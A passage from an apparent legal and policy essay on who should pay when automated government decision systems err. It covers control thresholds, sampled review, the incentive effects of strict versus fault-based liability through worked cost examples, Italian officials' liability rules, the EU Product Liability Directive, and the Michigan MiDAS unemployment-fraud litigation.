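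The office has the most control when it adopts the agent. It can demand a contract that keeps one version in place until staff have tested the next. It can also store every message and let the agent request documents but not draft refusals. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Restricting where a machine operates can make up for some of what people cannot control in the machine itself.

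If the threshold applies to the whole system, courts must decide how many errors are too many, and judges are reluctant to name a figure. In the passenger case, review showed that at least five out of six people whom the automated checks picked out in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The court still upheld the directive, on a narrow reading. It could tolerate so many errors because an officer has to review each match before the unit passes it on. The same proportion would be indefensible in a program that stopped people's benefits immediately.

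Measuring control at adoption would release almost no authority from responsibility, because nearly every authority can decide whether to buy a system. The test also reveals little about what happened later. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Sattlegger and colleagues quote, says that someone responsible for a task has a continuing duty to make sure that a process exists to carry it out, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it does not. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, similarly want reviewers to look at everything from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions. They point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions people made about it.

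It seems best to let the question determine where to look for control. The official who signed a refusal should be blamed only if she had real control over it. An authority should use a program only if it controls the system as a whole. If the claimant seeks damages under a fault rule, the court should look at the choice to adopt the system and at each later choice to keep it.

### Checking by sample

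An authority can move in stages from controlling single decisions to controlling a system. For example, a state might let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 400 after the AI issues them, and then check a weekly sample.

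For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. From the 101st patient, she can only correct it afterwards. From the 501st, she may never see most patients' prescriptions, although she can still notice if the AI is making more mistakes than it used to.

The patient numbers are large enough to reveal common errors. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients, and a more than 99% chance among the first 500. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that it appears among the first 500 is only 39%. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake she sees.

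The size of the sample also matters. If the AI wrote 400 prescriptions a week and the physician checked 20, each patient would have a one-in-20 chance of having her prescription checked. The physician could then have adequate control over the scheme but almost none over any one patient's treatment. If a patient came to harm, the operators could show that they had supervised the system, but not that anyone had looked at her case. Under a fault rule, careful sampling might defeat her claim.

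Sampling suits acne creams because the list of treatments is short and a poor choice usually does limited harm before somebody notices. It would suit rent support badly, since a family may lose its home before anyone reviews its file. A benefits office could review every refusal in advance and sample only the approvals. It should also decide beforehand what error rate would make it return to full review, and it should go back to the first stage whenever the supplier changes the model.

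### Whether a threshold rewards ignorance

Suppose two councils buy the same model. The first tests it, finds that 4% of the model's refusals are wrong and uses it anyway. The second uses it without ever testing it. If responsibility requires actual knowledge and control, the first council is liable and the second is not, although the second behaved worse. That rule would give councils a reason to stop testing, delete their logs and buy from the vendors that disclose the least.

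This is a serious objection to rules that end liability below a certain level of control. It does not apply to a rule that forbids the use of uncontrolled software, because under that rule the second council's ignorance makes its conduct unlawful.

An authority can be ignorant about its own system without intending to be. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people responsible for a system do not think to record how they designed and used it. If a decision is challenged two years later, nobody may be able to say who chose the training data or why, and the authority can truthfully tell the court that it does not know.

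The usual reply is to judge an authority by the control it could have secured. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition fits this view, because it covers people who are "in the position to understand" a system as well as those who do, and so includes the manager who left the test report unopened. Sattlegger and colleagues likewise hold that negligent or self-inflicted ignorance is no excuse. Loi and Spielkamp note that handing a task to a machine remains the human's own act, even when she understands the machine poorly. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

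Courts should limit which measures they count when deciding how much control an authority could have had. An authority can nearly always gain more control by spending more money, and it could have kept a great deal by leaving the decisions to its clerks. If a court counted every possible measure, almost no authority would fall below the threshold, and the test would in effect impose strict liability.

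Jeroen van den Hoven, who co-wrote *Designing for Responsibility*, suggested a limit in 1998. Officials who will rely on an information system should first check whether it is acceptable, and the cost of checking should be proportional to the cost they could reasonably expect if the system proved inadequate. Suppose a fraud model is likely to accuse 50 innocent families a year, costing each family €6,000. The expected harm is €300,000 a year, so a €40,000 audit is clearly worthwhile. If a parking-permit program is likely to make 20 mistakes a year that cost €30 each, the expected harm is €600, and having a clerk review complaints every few months is probably enough. Courts would have to estimate such figures roughly and allow for harm that has no price, such as the shame of a false accusation.

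The authority must also be able to use what it secures. Source code alone is not enough, and Del Vecchio and Bignoli want the person who checks the software to be competent to confirm or depart from its proposal. More documents are no substitute for that competence, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that too much information can hide what matters as effectively as too little.

A supplier's secrecy is a better excuse for a small council if every supplier refused access and the council had no workable alternative. If the supplier offered full logs for €400 a month and the council declined them to save money, it has no excuse, and a court should treat it as if it had bought and read them.

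## What happens if the authority always pays, or never does

An authority that never has to pay for its errors has little financial reason to spend €400 a month on logs. If it always has to pay, it will probably buy them, but it may also decide that a new program is not worth the risk, or use money meant for staff to pay compensation.

Cibella comes closest to setting out both dangers for automated decisions. She fears that the ordinary burden of proof gives authorities a kind of immunity in practice, because so many officials and programmers contribute to each decision that a claimant can hardly show who was at fault. But she also reports the view that making authorities check the programmers' work in detail would cancel the speed and efficiency they wanted from automation. Rosenthal (2007), in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, makes a similar argument about American public bodies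 in general. He thinks politicians invest more in preventing harm when they have to pay for it, but the payments hurt taxpayers and people who depend on public services, who did nothing wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to make 100,000 decisions a year. The software gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs the person affected €1,500, so 2,000 people lose €3 million in total. The agency could test the software properly for €0.8 million, which would cut the error rate to 0.5%, leaving 500 errors and a loss of €0.75 million. Testing is worthwhile because it would prevent €2.25 million in losses, more than it costs.

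Assume for now that the agency cares only about its own budget. If it always pays for errors, it tests the software, because tests and compensation together cost €1.55 million, against €3 million in compensation without tests. If it never pays, it doesn't test, because testing would cost it €0.8 million and save it nothing. If it pays only when it had control, the result depends on the software. If the program follows written rules that staff can read and correct, the agency has control, so it pays for errors and tests the program, as it would under strict liability.

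Now a supplier offers a system that nobody can explain or correct. It costs €0.5 million less than the first program, but it gets 4% of decisions wrong, and testing does not improve it. Its errors would cost 4,000 people a total of €6 million. The table shows what each option would cost the agency under each rule, in millions of euros, excluding the price of the first program.

| Option | Loss to the people affected, before compensation | Agency always pays | Agency never pays | Agency pays only when it had control |
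|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, untested | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| First program, tested | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Opaque system | 6.00 | 5.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

An agency that always pays keeps the first program and tests it. An agency that never pays buys the opaque system, which saves it €0.5 million. An agency that pays only when it had control also buys the opaque system, and has a much stronger reason to do so because it saves €0.5 million on the price and another €1.55 million on tests and compensation.

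The difference becomes clearer if the opaque system costs €1 million more than the first program instead of €0.5 million less. An agency that never pays would then refuse it. An agency that pays only when it had control would still buy it, because nobody can control the system and the agency would therefore avoid a bill of €1.55 million by spending the extra €1 million. Courts can remove this incentive by treating the purchase itself as a choice the agency controlled.

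Strict liability does not always lead to more care, however. If testing cost €2.5 million, an agency that always pays would spend €3.25 million with tests and €3 million without them. It would skip the tests and make 2,000 errors a year, as many as if it never paid. The people affected would at least get their €1,500 back. Under a fault rule they would probably get nothing, because a court would be unlikely to call it careless to skip tests that cost more than they save.

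The example also assumes that everyone who loses money claims compensation. Schwartz (2016) notes in *How Governments Pay* that many people who have been harmed never sue. If only a quarter of them claimed, an agency that skipped the €0.8 million tests would pay €0.75 million in compensation, while one that tested would spend almost €1 million on tests and compensation together. The agency would therefore stop testing. In this example, strict liability makes testing worthwhile for the agency only if more than about 36% of the people affected claim. A law that made the agency find and pay them without waiting for claims would give it a much stronger reason to test.

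### Whether authorities would give up useful software

Strict liability could keep a good program out of use, particularly if it applied only to software. Suppose clerks would get 3% of the same decisions wrong, causing losses of €4.5 million, but the agency had to pay only where a claimant could prove carelessness, which was possible for a third of the errors. The clerks' errors would cost the agency €1.5 million, while testing the program and paying for its errors would cost €1.55 million. If the two methods otherwise cost the same, the agency would save €50,000 by keeping the clerks, even though they would make 2,500 more mistakes. Applying the same rule to clerks and software would remove this incentive.

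Compensation bills also do not reflect the benefits of software. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, points out that software can free public employees for complex cases. The people who benefit do not pay the agency for this, so an agency that looked only at its legal costs would undervalue the program.

Rosenthal, who was a senior official in Chicago's city government before he became a law professor, gives some reason to doubt that liability would lead authorities to withdraw services. Lawyers he supervised used to argue in draft briefs that cities might stop providing police or fire services if liability made them too expensive. He regularly deleted the argument because no politician would ever propose it. Withdrawing software is more plausible, though, because an authority can drop a program and keep providing the service by hand.

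Small authorities have more reason to be cautious than large ones. Serkin (2006) argues that American local governments are averse to risk, so the prospect of a large judgment for taking private property may deter them too much. He would therefore reduce the compensation they owe. A national ministry can pay a bill of €3 million, but a town with a budget of €10 million might refuse a program that is better than its clerks on average, because one bad year could ruin the town.

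Compensation takes money from services. For €3 million the agency could employ 60 officials at €50,000 each. But the 2,000 people have lost that €3 million whether or not the agency pays, and if it doesn't, they have to cut their own spending instead. The additional cost of compensation is the cost of handling claims, which can be considerable, as the administration budget for the second Robodebt settlement shows.

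### Votes and budgets

A firm that has to pay for its mistakes makes less profit, but it is less obvious what a minister loses. In 2000 the American law professor Daryl Levinson argued that governments respond to votes rather than money, so nobody can predict how having to pay damages will affect them. The minister does not pay the €3 million personally, and he loses votes only if voters notice and mind. Compensation might even help him by satisfying people who would otherwise have campaigned against the program.

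According to Rosenthal, Levinson persuaded most American legal scholars. Rosenthal agreed that governments respond to politics, but not that the effect of damages is unpredictable. Chicago employed risk managers and a legal department that fought claims vigorously, whereas his colleagues there should have been indifferent to lawsuits if the effect were unpredictable. He argued that politicians win elections partly by spending money on their supporters while keeping taxes low. Money paid to claimants doesn't help them do this, and claimants aren't grateful for it because they think the city owed it to them. Politicians therefore have a reason to prevent the harm that leads to claims.

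This is a good reply to the idea that politicians don't care about damages, but it doesn't show that they respond by making fewer mistakes. A city can also save money by fighting claims harder. In the worked example, the agency could spend €0.8 million on lawyers instead of on tests. If the lawyers defeated half the claims, the agency would pay €2.3 million in total instead of €3 million, and the software would be no better.

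Myriam Gilles, another American law professor, argued that lawsuits also put political pressure on governments by revealing damaging information. Rosenthal doubts this, because journalists and political opponents already have strong reasons to look for scandals. He adds that a police investigation uncovered the Ramparts corruption scandal in Los Angeles. Robodebt partly supports his view, since many of the most damaging documents came out through the Royal Commission after the first class action had ended.

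Robodebt also shows how late compensation can come. The court approved the second settlement 11 years after the Cabinet approved the scheme, and by then a different party was in government. Ministers who are thinking about the next election have little reason to fear damages that a later government will pay.

### What happened in American police departments

Much of the evidence on how public bodies react to damages comes from the American police. Schwartz asked 140 cities, counties and states how they paid when someone won or settled a case against their police, and got usable information about 100. Half of the police agencies contributed something toward these payments.

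Contributing to damages often made no financial difference to the agencies. Some received a special allocation for lawsuits. They could not spend what was left on anything else, and if the money ran out, the city or state paid the rest. Among the 62 largest agencies, which had no outside insurer, at least 60% felt no financial effect from the cases they lost. Charging damages to the department that caused the harm is therefore not enough to ensure that it bears the loss, because whoever sets its budget can give the money back.

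Smaller jurisdictions usually relied on insurers, and could face more pressure even if the police paid nothing themselves. Insurers sometimes demanded new policies or staff changes. Some agencies that refused lost their coverage and closed.

Schwartz asked officials in six places where lawsuits put financial pressure on the police whether this changed how the agencies worked. Five of the agencies paid damages directly from their own budgets. Officials at two of them said this made them try harder to prevent claims. At the California Highway Patrol, for instance, lawyers reviewed claims for lessons. Officials at the other three said they would train and supervise officers just as carefully even if they did not have to pay. In the sixth place, Albuquerque, the risk manager valued charging the police department for lawsuits because it showed the police what their lawsuits cost and created political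 pressure to reduce them.

Officials have an interest in describing their own agencies favourably, and Schwartz considers six interviews far too few to settle the question. Several agencies that felt the financial cost had still faced serious allegations of misconduct. Binder, O'Rourke and Su (2023) are more sceptical that damages deter the police, because commercial insurance and public borrowing largely finance the judgments, and political pressure and changes in the law protect police budgets from cuts.

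A newer study examines what happened when costs rose sharply for Vallejo, a California city in a pool of public bodies that shared the cost of claims. Members contributed mainly according to their payroll, so a city with a badly behaved police force paid at about the same rate as a well-run one. In 2017 cases against Vallejo's police made up more than 28% of the pool's payouts. The pool decided to make the city bear the first $2.5 million of its liabilities instead of the first $500,000. Vallejo left in July 2018 and bought cover on the insurance market. Its annual contribution more than doubled to $852,775, with a deductible of $2 million, and the city appointed a risk manager.

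Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, used data from 893 other Californian agencies to estimate how many violent crimes Vallejo's police would have solved if the city had stayed in the pool. Before the city left, they solved about 34 a month. About eight months after it left, they were solving roughly 30 more a month than the estimate. Outside complaints against officers also fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations started by the department rose from six to 12.

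The result counts against the fear that costly mistakes make public servants stop doing their jobs. It is weaker evidence that the cost leads them to make fewer mistakes, because Clark had no comparable monthly figures on misconduct and two years of complaints could differ by chance. Vallejo changed its insurer, its costs and its management at the same time, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

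Authorities that use software might respond to liability more strongly than police departments. A police chief who wants fewer claims has to influence hundreds of officers on the street, whereas the head of a benefits agency can order one set of tests that affects every decision. But police cases often involve serious injuries and large awards. A €1,500 error attracts less attention, and many people will not think it worth suing over. The police evidence therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much more testing strict liability would produce, but it suggests that liability works better when the people who choose the software notice how much the authority pays in compensation.

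### Rules in between

A presumption of fault, of the kind Italian courts already use, would make the agency pay unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The agency would then test the first program for €0.8 million, because it could use the test reports to avoid a bill of €3 million. It would have a stronger reason to test than under strict liability, since it would not have to pay for the remaining errors. But the 500 people affected by those errors would get nothing. If testing cost €2.5 million and a court accepted that skipping it was reasonable, all 2,000 people affected would get nothing.

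The presumption would discourage the opaque system only if courts rejected opacity as an excuse. If they accepted that excuse, the agency might avoid paying any of the €6 million.

Cibella describes a 2020 resolution in which the European Parliament proposed combining strict liability with presumed fault. Operators of high-risk artificial intelligence would have been strictly liable unless force majeure had caused the harm. They could not have avoided paying by proving that they were careful or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Operators of other systems would have been liable for fault, which the court would have presumed. The proposal, which never became law, would have stopped authorities from gaining by giving up control of high-risk systems, but it would have led to arguments about which systems were high-risk.

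Rosenthal defends caps on compensation because they protect the authority's budget. Whether the authority still takes care depends on how high the cap is. With a cap of €1,000 per person, it would spend €2 million without tests and €1.3 million with them, so it would still test. With a cap of €500, it would spend €1 million without tests and €1.05 million with them, so it would stop. In this example, testing saves the authority money only if the cap is above about €533.

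Real losses also vary more than those in the example. If most people lose €200 and a few lose their homes, a cap of €1,000 makes no difference to most claimants but compensates those few for almost none of their loss. For a small town, insurance is probably better than a cap, because it replaces the risk of a ruinous bill with a yearly premium and still lets people with large losses recover them in full.

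A fund could pay people without requiring proof of fault. Cibella reports a proposal for producers, owners and users of artificial intelligence to jointly finance a fund that would pay when nobody could identify who was responsible. The state would contribute if the fund ran short. Public authorities could run a similar fund for everyone who lost money through a wrong automated decision. Claimants would avoid a long lawsuit and would not need to know whether an official, a supplier or the model had caused the error.

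But a fund can weaken each agency's reason to take care, much as Vallejo's pool did. If 20 agencies shared its costs equally, an agency that spent €0.8 million on tests would save the fund €2.25 million but receive only €112,500 of that saving, so each agency would leave the testing to the others. To prevent this, the fund would have to charge agencies more when their software caused more losses. Its managers could also make testing a condition of membership, as insurers sometimes do with police training.

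Correcting errors quickly may help people more than compensating them late. Suppose each person's €1,500 loss builds up at €250 a month over six months, as someone without benefits borrows money and falls behind with the rent. If a review team that costs €0.6 million a year finds and corrects every error within a month, the 2,000 people lose €0.5 million instead of €3 million. The team and these losses cost €1.1 million in total, less than the €1.55 million for testing the software and bearing the remaining errors.

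Cibella recounts that in 2015 an administrative court in Trento held that an employee who learns of a software fault in time must do what the applicant can legitimately expect, and is responsible for failing to act. The court rejected the idea that staff may watch a computerised procedure with passive resignation, as if it were a separate administration. An employee has this duty even without having foreseen the fault or understood the program. But the duty begins only when somebody reports a problem, and many people who are wrongly refused will assume the refusal is correct.

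If the agency never owed damages, it would have no financial reason to pay for the review team. A legislature could provide one by making the agency pay €250 for each month an error remains uncorrected after the first, regardless of fault or control. A slow agency would owe €2.5 million a year, so spending €0.6 million on the review team would be well worth it. Each person would bear at most €250. This rule suits benefits, which an agency can start paying again at any time, but not the case of the teacher in Rome, because the ministry could have given her the post only by taking it away from a colleague already working there.

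## Whether the official or the supplier should bear the loss

A benefits agency that has paid €3 million in compensation may seek to recover the money from the officials who approved the wrong decisions or from the firm that supplied the software. That dispute is separate from the claimants' and does not affect them, because they have already been paid.

An official's lack of control matters mainly in this later dispute. If she had 126 seconds to read each file, the agency has little reason to ask her for money, but the short time doesn't reduce the loss to the person she wrongly refused. A court can therefore excuse the official and still hold the agency liable. German law makes the state's liability depend on an official's fault, but even it separates the state's liability from the official's to some extent. Ordinary carelessness makes the state liable, but under Article 34 of the Basic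 Law the state can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence.

### What Italian officials owe the public purse

Italian officials who cause a loss of public money answer to the Corte dei conti, a court of auditors with its own prosecutors. Del Vecchio and Bignoli distinguish direct from indirect losses. A loss is direct if, for example, software awards a grant to someone who does not qualify, the recipient relies on the grant in good faith, and the authority can no longer cancel it. A loss is indirect if the authority has to compensate someone harmed by its decision, as the ministry had to compensate the teacher in Rome. The five-year time limit for recovering an indirect loss starts only when the judgment is final and the authority has paid.

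Officials owe this money only if they acted with intent or gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A 1957 statute sets the same limit when an injured person sues an official directly. An official who makes an ordinary mistake therefore pays nothing, and the public bears the cost.

During the pandemic, the government reduced officials' liability further. Under a 2020 decree, which later laws extended to the end of 2025, officials who caused a loss by acting were liable only for intent, while those who caused one by failing to act were still liable for gross negligence. The government wanted to discourage "defensive bureaucracy", in which officials delay decisions or refuse to sign them because they fear having to pay.

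The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in judgment 132/2024, mainly because it was a temporary response to an emergency. The court reasoned that the legislature must divide the risk of administration between the authority and the official, so that the prospect of liability encourages officials to act rather than deterring them. Officials must achieve results under numerous and often unclear rules, which makes mistakes more likely. But if they were permanently liable only for intent, the public would bear too much of the risk and nothing would deter gross carelessness. The court suggested a lasting reform, which might define gross negligence more narrowly, cap what officials owe and use insurance.

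The judgment did not involve software. If it had, the decree's distinction between acting and failing to act would have been hard to apply, because an official who approves 200 refusals without reading them has acted by signing them and also failed to act by not reading them.

Law 1/2026, in force since January, drops that distinction and follows much of the court's advice. An official is now grossly negligent if she manifestly breaks the applicable law, misreads the facts, asserts a fact that the case documents indisputably rule out, or denies one that they indisputably establish. She is not grossly negligent if she relied on the prevailing case law or on the opinion of a competent authority. Unless she acted with intent or enriched herself unlawfully, she owes at most 30% of the loss, and never more than twice her gross annual pay. People who take posts managing public money must also insure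 themselves.

If an official had been grossly negligent in the Rome case, she would have owed at most €6,337 of the €21,124.79 under these rules. If the same error had cost 500 teachers €20,000 each, the ministry would have owed €10 million. An official earning €45,000 a year would have owed at most €90,000, or 0.9% of the total. Although personal liability may frighten officials, it cannot cover losses that large.

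### Following the software or departing from it

Del Vecchio and Bignoli point out that an authority may be liable for following a program's result or for departing from it, and the official in charge must also choose whether to follow it. They fear that some officials will stop feeling responsible and accept every result, while others will distrust the program so much that they reject sound ones.

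Under the 2026 definition, much depends on what is in the file. If software drafts a refusal because a woman sent no payslip, but the payslip is in her file, an official who signs the refusal asserts something that the documents exclude, which is close to the statutory wording. The part of the definition about facts does not mention how long the official had to read the file, though a court would probably consider the official's workload. An official who had reviewed the December placements in Rome would have been safe, because nothing in front of her would have shown that the program had skipped anyone.

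Documents cannot prove or disprove a learned model's prediction that one teacher will suit a school better than another, so an official would rarely be grossly negligent for accepting or rejecting it. Departing from a program that applies fixed rules is riskier. If the law ranks teachers by points and the program has applied the ranking correctly, an official who appoints a lower-ranked teacher breaks a clear rule.

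Officials might argue that following software the ministry has approved deserves the same protection as following a competent authority's opinion. If courts agreed, signing would always be safe and disagreeing would carry a risk, so cautious officials would sign everything and their review would be worthless. If courts instead treated every signature on a wrong result as gross negligence, officials would redo each case by hand or avoid the software. Courts would do better to ask whether the official ignored something plain in the file or the law, and to apply that test whether the official followed the software or overrode it.

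Making officials liable for losses of public money also discourages wrong payments more than wrong refusals. A wrong payment costs the public money immediately, whereas a wrong refusal costs it nothing unless the applicant wins compensation. An official who worries about the auditors therefore has a reason to check approvals more carefully than refusals, even though a wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent.

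### Recovering money from a supplier

An authority's usual claim against a supplier is for breach of contract. It must show that the supplier promised something, such as software that complies with the law, and did not deliver it. A supplier that built exactly what the authority ordered has a good defence. If the Rome program had been written by an outside firm, that firm could have pointed to the ministry's order.

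An authority with a sound claim against the supplier may still recover little, because contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for instance at a year's fees. If those fees are €300,000, an authority that has paid €3 million in compensation can recover at most a tenth of it. The supplier may also treat its code, training data and test results as trade secrets, and without a contractual right to inspect them the authority may never find the fault. Even with full access, the cause may be impossible to trace. If one firm supplied a language model, another adapted it and the authority chose the data, each can blame the others.

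Italian authorities may have another route because, according to Del Vecchio and Bignoli, a supplier whose system carries out part of an authority's inquiry can come under the jurisdiction of the Corte dei conti, much as an official does. But the supplier is then liable only for intent or gross negligence, and nobody pays if it is unclear which component caused the harm. This treats suppliers more leniently than a civil claim by the injured person would. A firm that knowingly breaks a contractual duty, such as maintaining the system or checking the data, may count as acting with intent, so authorities have good reason to write such duties into their contracts.

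Authorities sometimes recover large sums from software firms. In March 2024 a federal court in Colorado awarded the City of Fort Collins $19.9 million in a civil fraud case against a software company (City of Fort Collins, 2024). But the award covered the city's own project costs, with interest, and did not compensate people harmed by wrong decisions.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective software, including AI. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. To make claims easier to prove, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer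 cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves. A teacher's lost salary and a wrongly refused benefit are purely economic losses, so the directive will not help most people harmed by wrong administrative decisions.

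Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so someone who became clinically depressed after a false debt notice could claim for the illness and the earnings she lost through it, but not for the debt. She would also have to show that the software was defective. The directive defines defectiveness mainly in terms of the safety people are entitled to expect, which suits a faulty brake better than a faulty benefits calculation.

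An authority cannot claim for its own losses under the directive, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. If it has compensated someone for an injury, it may be able to take over that person's claim against the manufacturer, but only for damage the directive covers.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful. It kept the requirement of fault, but it covered every kind of damage that national law compensates, including purely economic loss, and it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, so claims for purely economic loss against suppliers still depend mostly on national law.

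### Michigan's fraud software

In Michigan, people who had received unemployment benefits sued the state in one case, and its officials and suppliers in another, over the same software. According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the software, called MiDAS, with private contractors in 2011 and put it into service in October 2013. No human took part in many of the decisions about whether a person had committed fraud.

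According to Judge Batchelder, who partly dissented from the 2023 ruling, a MiDAS investigation could start when a former employer objected to a claim, and the agency accepted such objections without question. An investigation could also start when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with her earnings. MiDAS averaged those earnings over each quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over longer periods.

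MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but the program ignored the answer "no". Another asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for her, MiDAS found her guilty of fraud. Four other answers led to a demand for repayment without a finding of fraud, and only "Other" took her out of the automatic process.

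MiDAS also found fraud if the agency did not receive a reply within ten days. According to a federal investigation that Batchelder cites, most findings resulted from these missing replies. MiDAS searched records going back six years and wrote to old addresses, or sent emails asking people to check accounts they no longer used. State auditors later found that staff had left more than 90% of calls to the number on the notices unanswered.

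A person found guilty had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times their value and interest of 1% a month. A payment of $400 could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. The state collected these debts from tax refunds and wages.

The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the first review found 93% of the findings it examined to be wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the numbers at 20,965 out of 22,427. The claimants' lawyers attributed the figure to the state's Auditor General, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that the state never produced such a report and that the lawyers took the figure from news articles.

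The agency's full review is better evidence. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that it covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. The investigators clearly left many errors in place, but the gap does not measure how much they helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money without intending fraud, so the 85% is the error rate for accusations of fraud, not for findings of overpayment.

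The state gained financially from false accusations for a time before the agency promised refunds of $20.8 million. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding the agency's penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. The news service MIRS later reported that part of the refund money would come from this fund.

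### The case against the state

Grant Bauserman received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

Bauserman and two others sued the agency in 2015 for taking their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to respond. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the court's 2019 ruling that people had to claim within six months of first losing property, which excluded one of the three original claimants. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), only people from whom the state first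 took money on or after 9 March 2015 could join the class action.

In July 2022 the court decided by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of their constitutional rights. They cannot do so where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or where that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority also held that the state is liable for its agents' actions whether or not they were following official policy. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

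The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, so no court decided whether MiDAS had violated the claimants' rights. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that the settlement received final approval on 29 January 2024. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the legislature had set the money aside, and the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least 100% for those they could represent. People who had lost money before the cut-off date received nothing from this settlement, although the agency paid refunds separately.

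### The case against officials and suppliers

Patti Cahoo and others sued 19 agency employees and three contractors in federal court in 2017. They relied on section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from individuals and firms that violate constitutional rights while exercising state power. It does not allow such claims against a state, and it does not make supervisors liable just because they were in charge, so the claimants had to show what each defendant had done.

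This was difficult because responsibility for MiDAS had passed among many people. The District Court explains that Clay Tierney led the project, but it had dismissed the claim against him because the complaint contained little about him beyond his job title. Sharon Moffett-Massey became director six months after MiDAS started and later stopped the automatic fraud findings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, had advised against the program's rules for finding fraud, so the court held that he could not be responsible for them. But in 2021 it allowed the claims against him and Moffett-Massey to go to a jury, mainly over their roles in the questionnaires and notices.

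The two officials appealed, claiming qualified immunity. This American doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time, which usually means courts had already decided a similar case. The Sixth Circuit had refused them immunity at an early stage in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), when the claimants alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits without a hearing.

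By 2023 only four claimants remained. None had lost ongoing benefits, and the state had taken their money months or years after sending notices that explained how to appeal. Two of the three judges held that no earlier case clearly made this procedure unconstitutional, and granted both officials immunity. They agreed that the program was hard to defend as policy, but said they would have ruled the same way if staff had done all the work by hand. Batchelder thought the harm occurred when MiDAS made its findings, and a jury should decide whether people had received proper warning.

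The state could not rely on a similar defence. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that governmental immunity does not bar claims for breaches of the Michigan constitution. The state therefore paid $20 million over MiDAS. The two officials owed no damages, but Moffett-Massey lost her post when the agency got a new director.

The other suppliers' defences were less successful. FAST Enterprises, which built the system, argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The District Court replied that Michigan law already required claims to be examined by people, and that FAST had agreed to make its templates comply with the law. CSG Government Solutions had helped the state write its tender, which asked for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The agency also followed CSG's recommendation to spread earnings across a period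 in some cases, but ignored its advice to make the questionnaire clearer. The court considered it foreseeable that an agency would follow an expert's advice, so CSG could not avoid liability merely because the agency had the final say.

These rulings allowed the claims to continue but did not establish that either firm was liable. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the four claimants dropped the case in January 2024. They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The state had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. Even if FAST had paid the whole settlement, it would have cost the firm less than 0.4% of what the state had paid it.

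### Who could have prevented the error

The agency could have prevented most of MiDAS's false accusations, because it decided what to order and could switch off the automatic findings, as it eventually did. Making the state pay therefore put the cost on the body with the most power over the system. But the state paid late, as it did with Robodebt. The MiDAS settlement received final approval more than eight years after the automatic findings were switched off.

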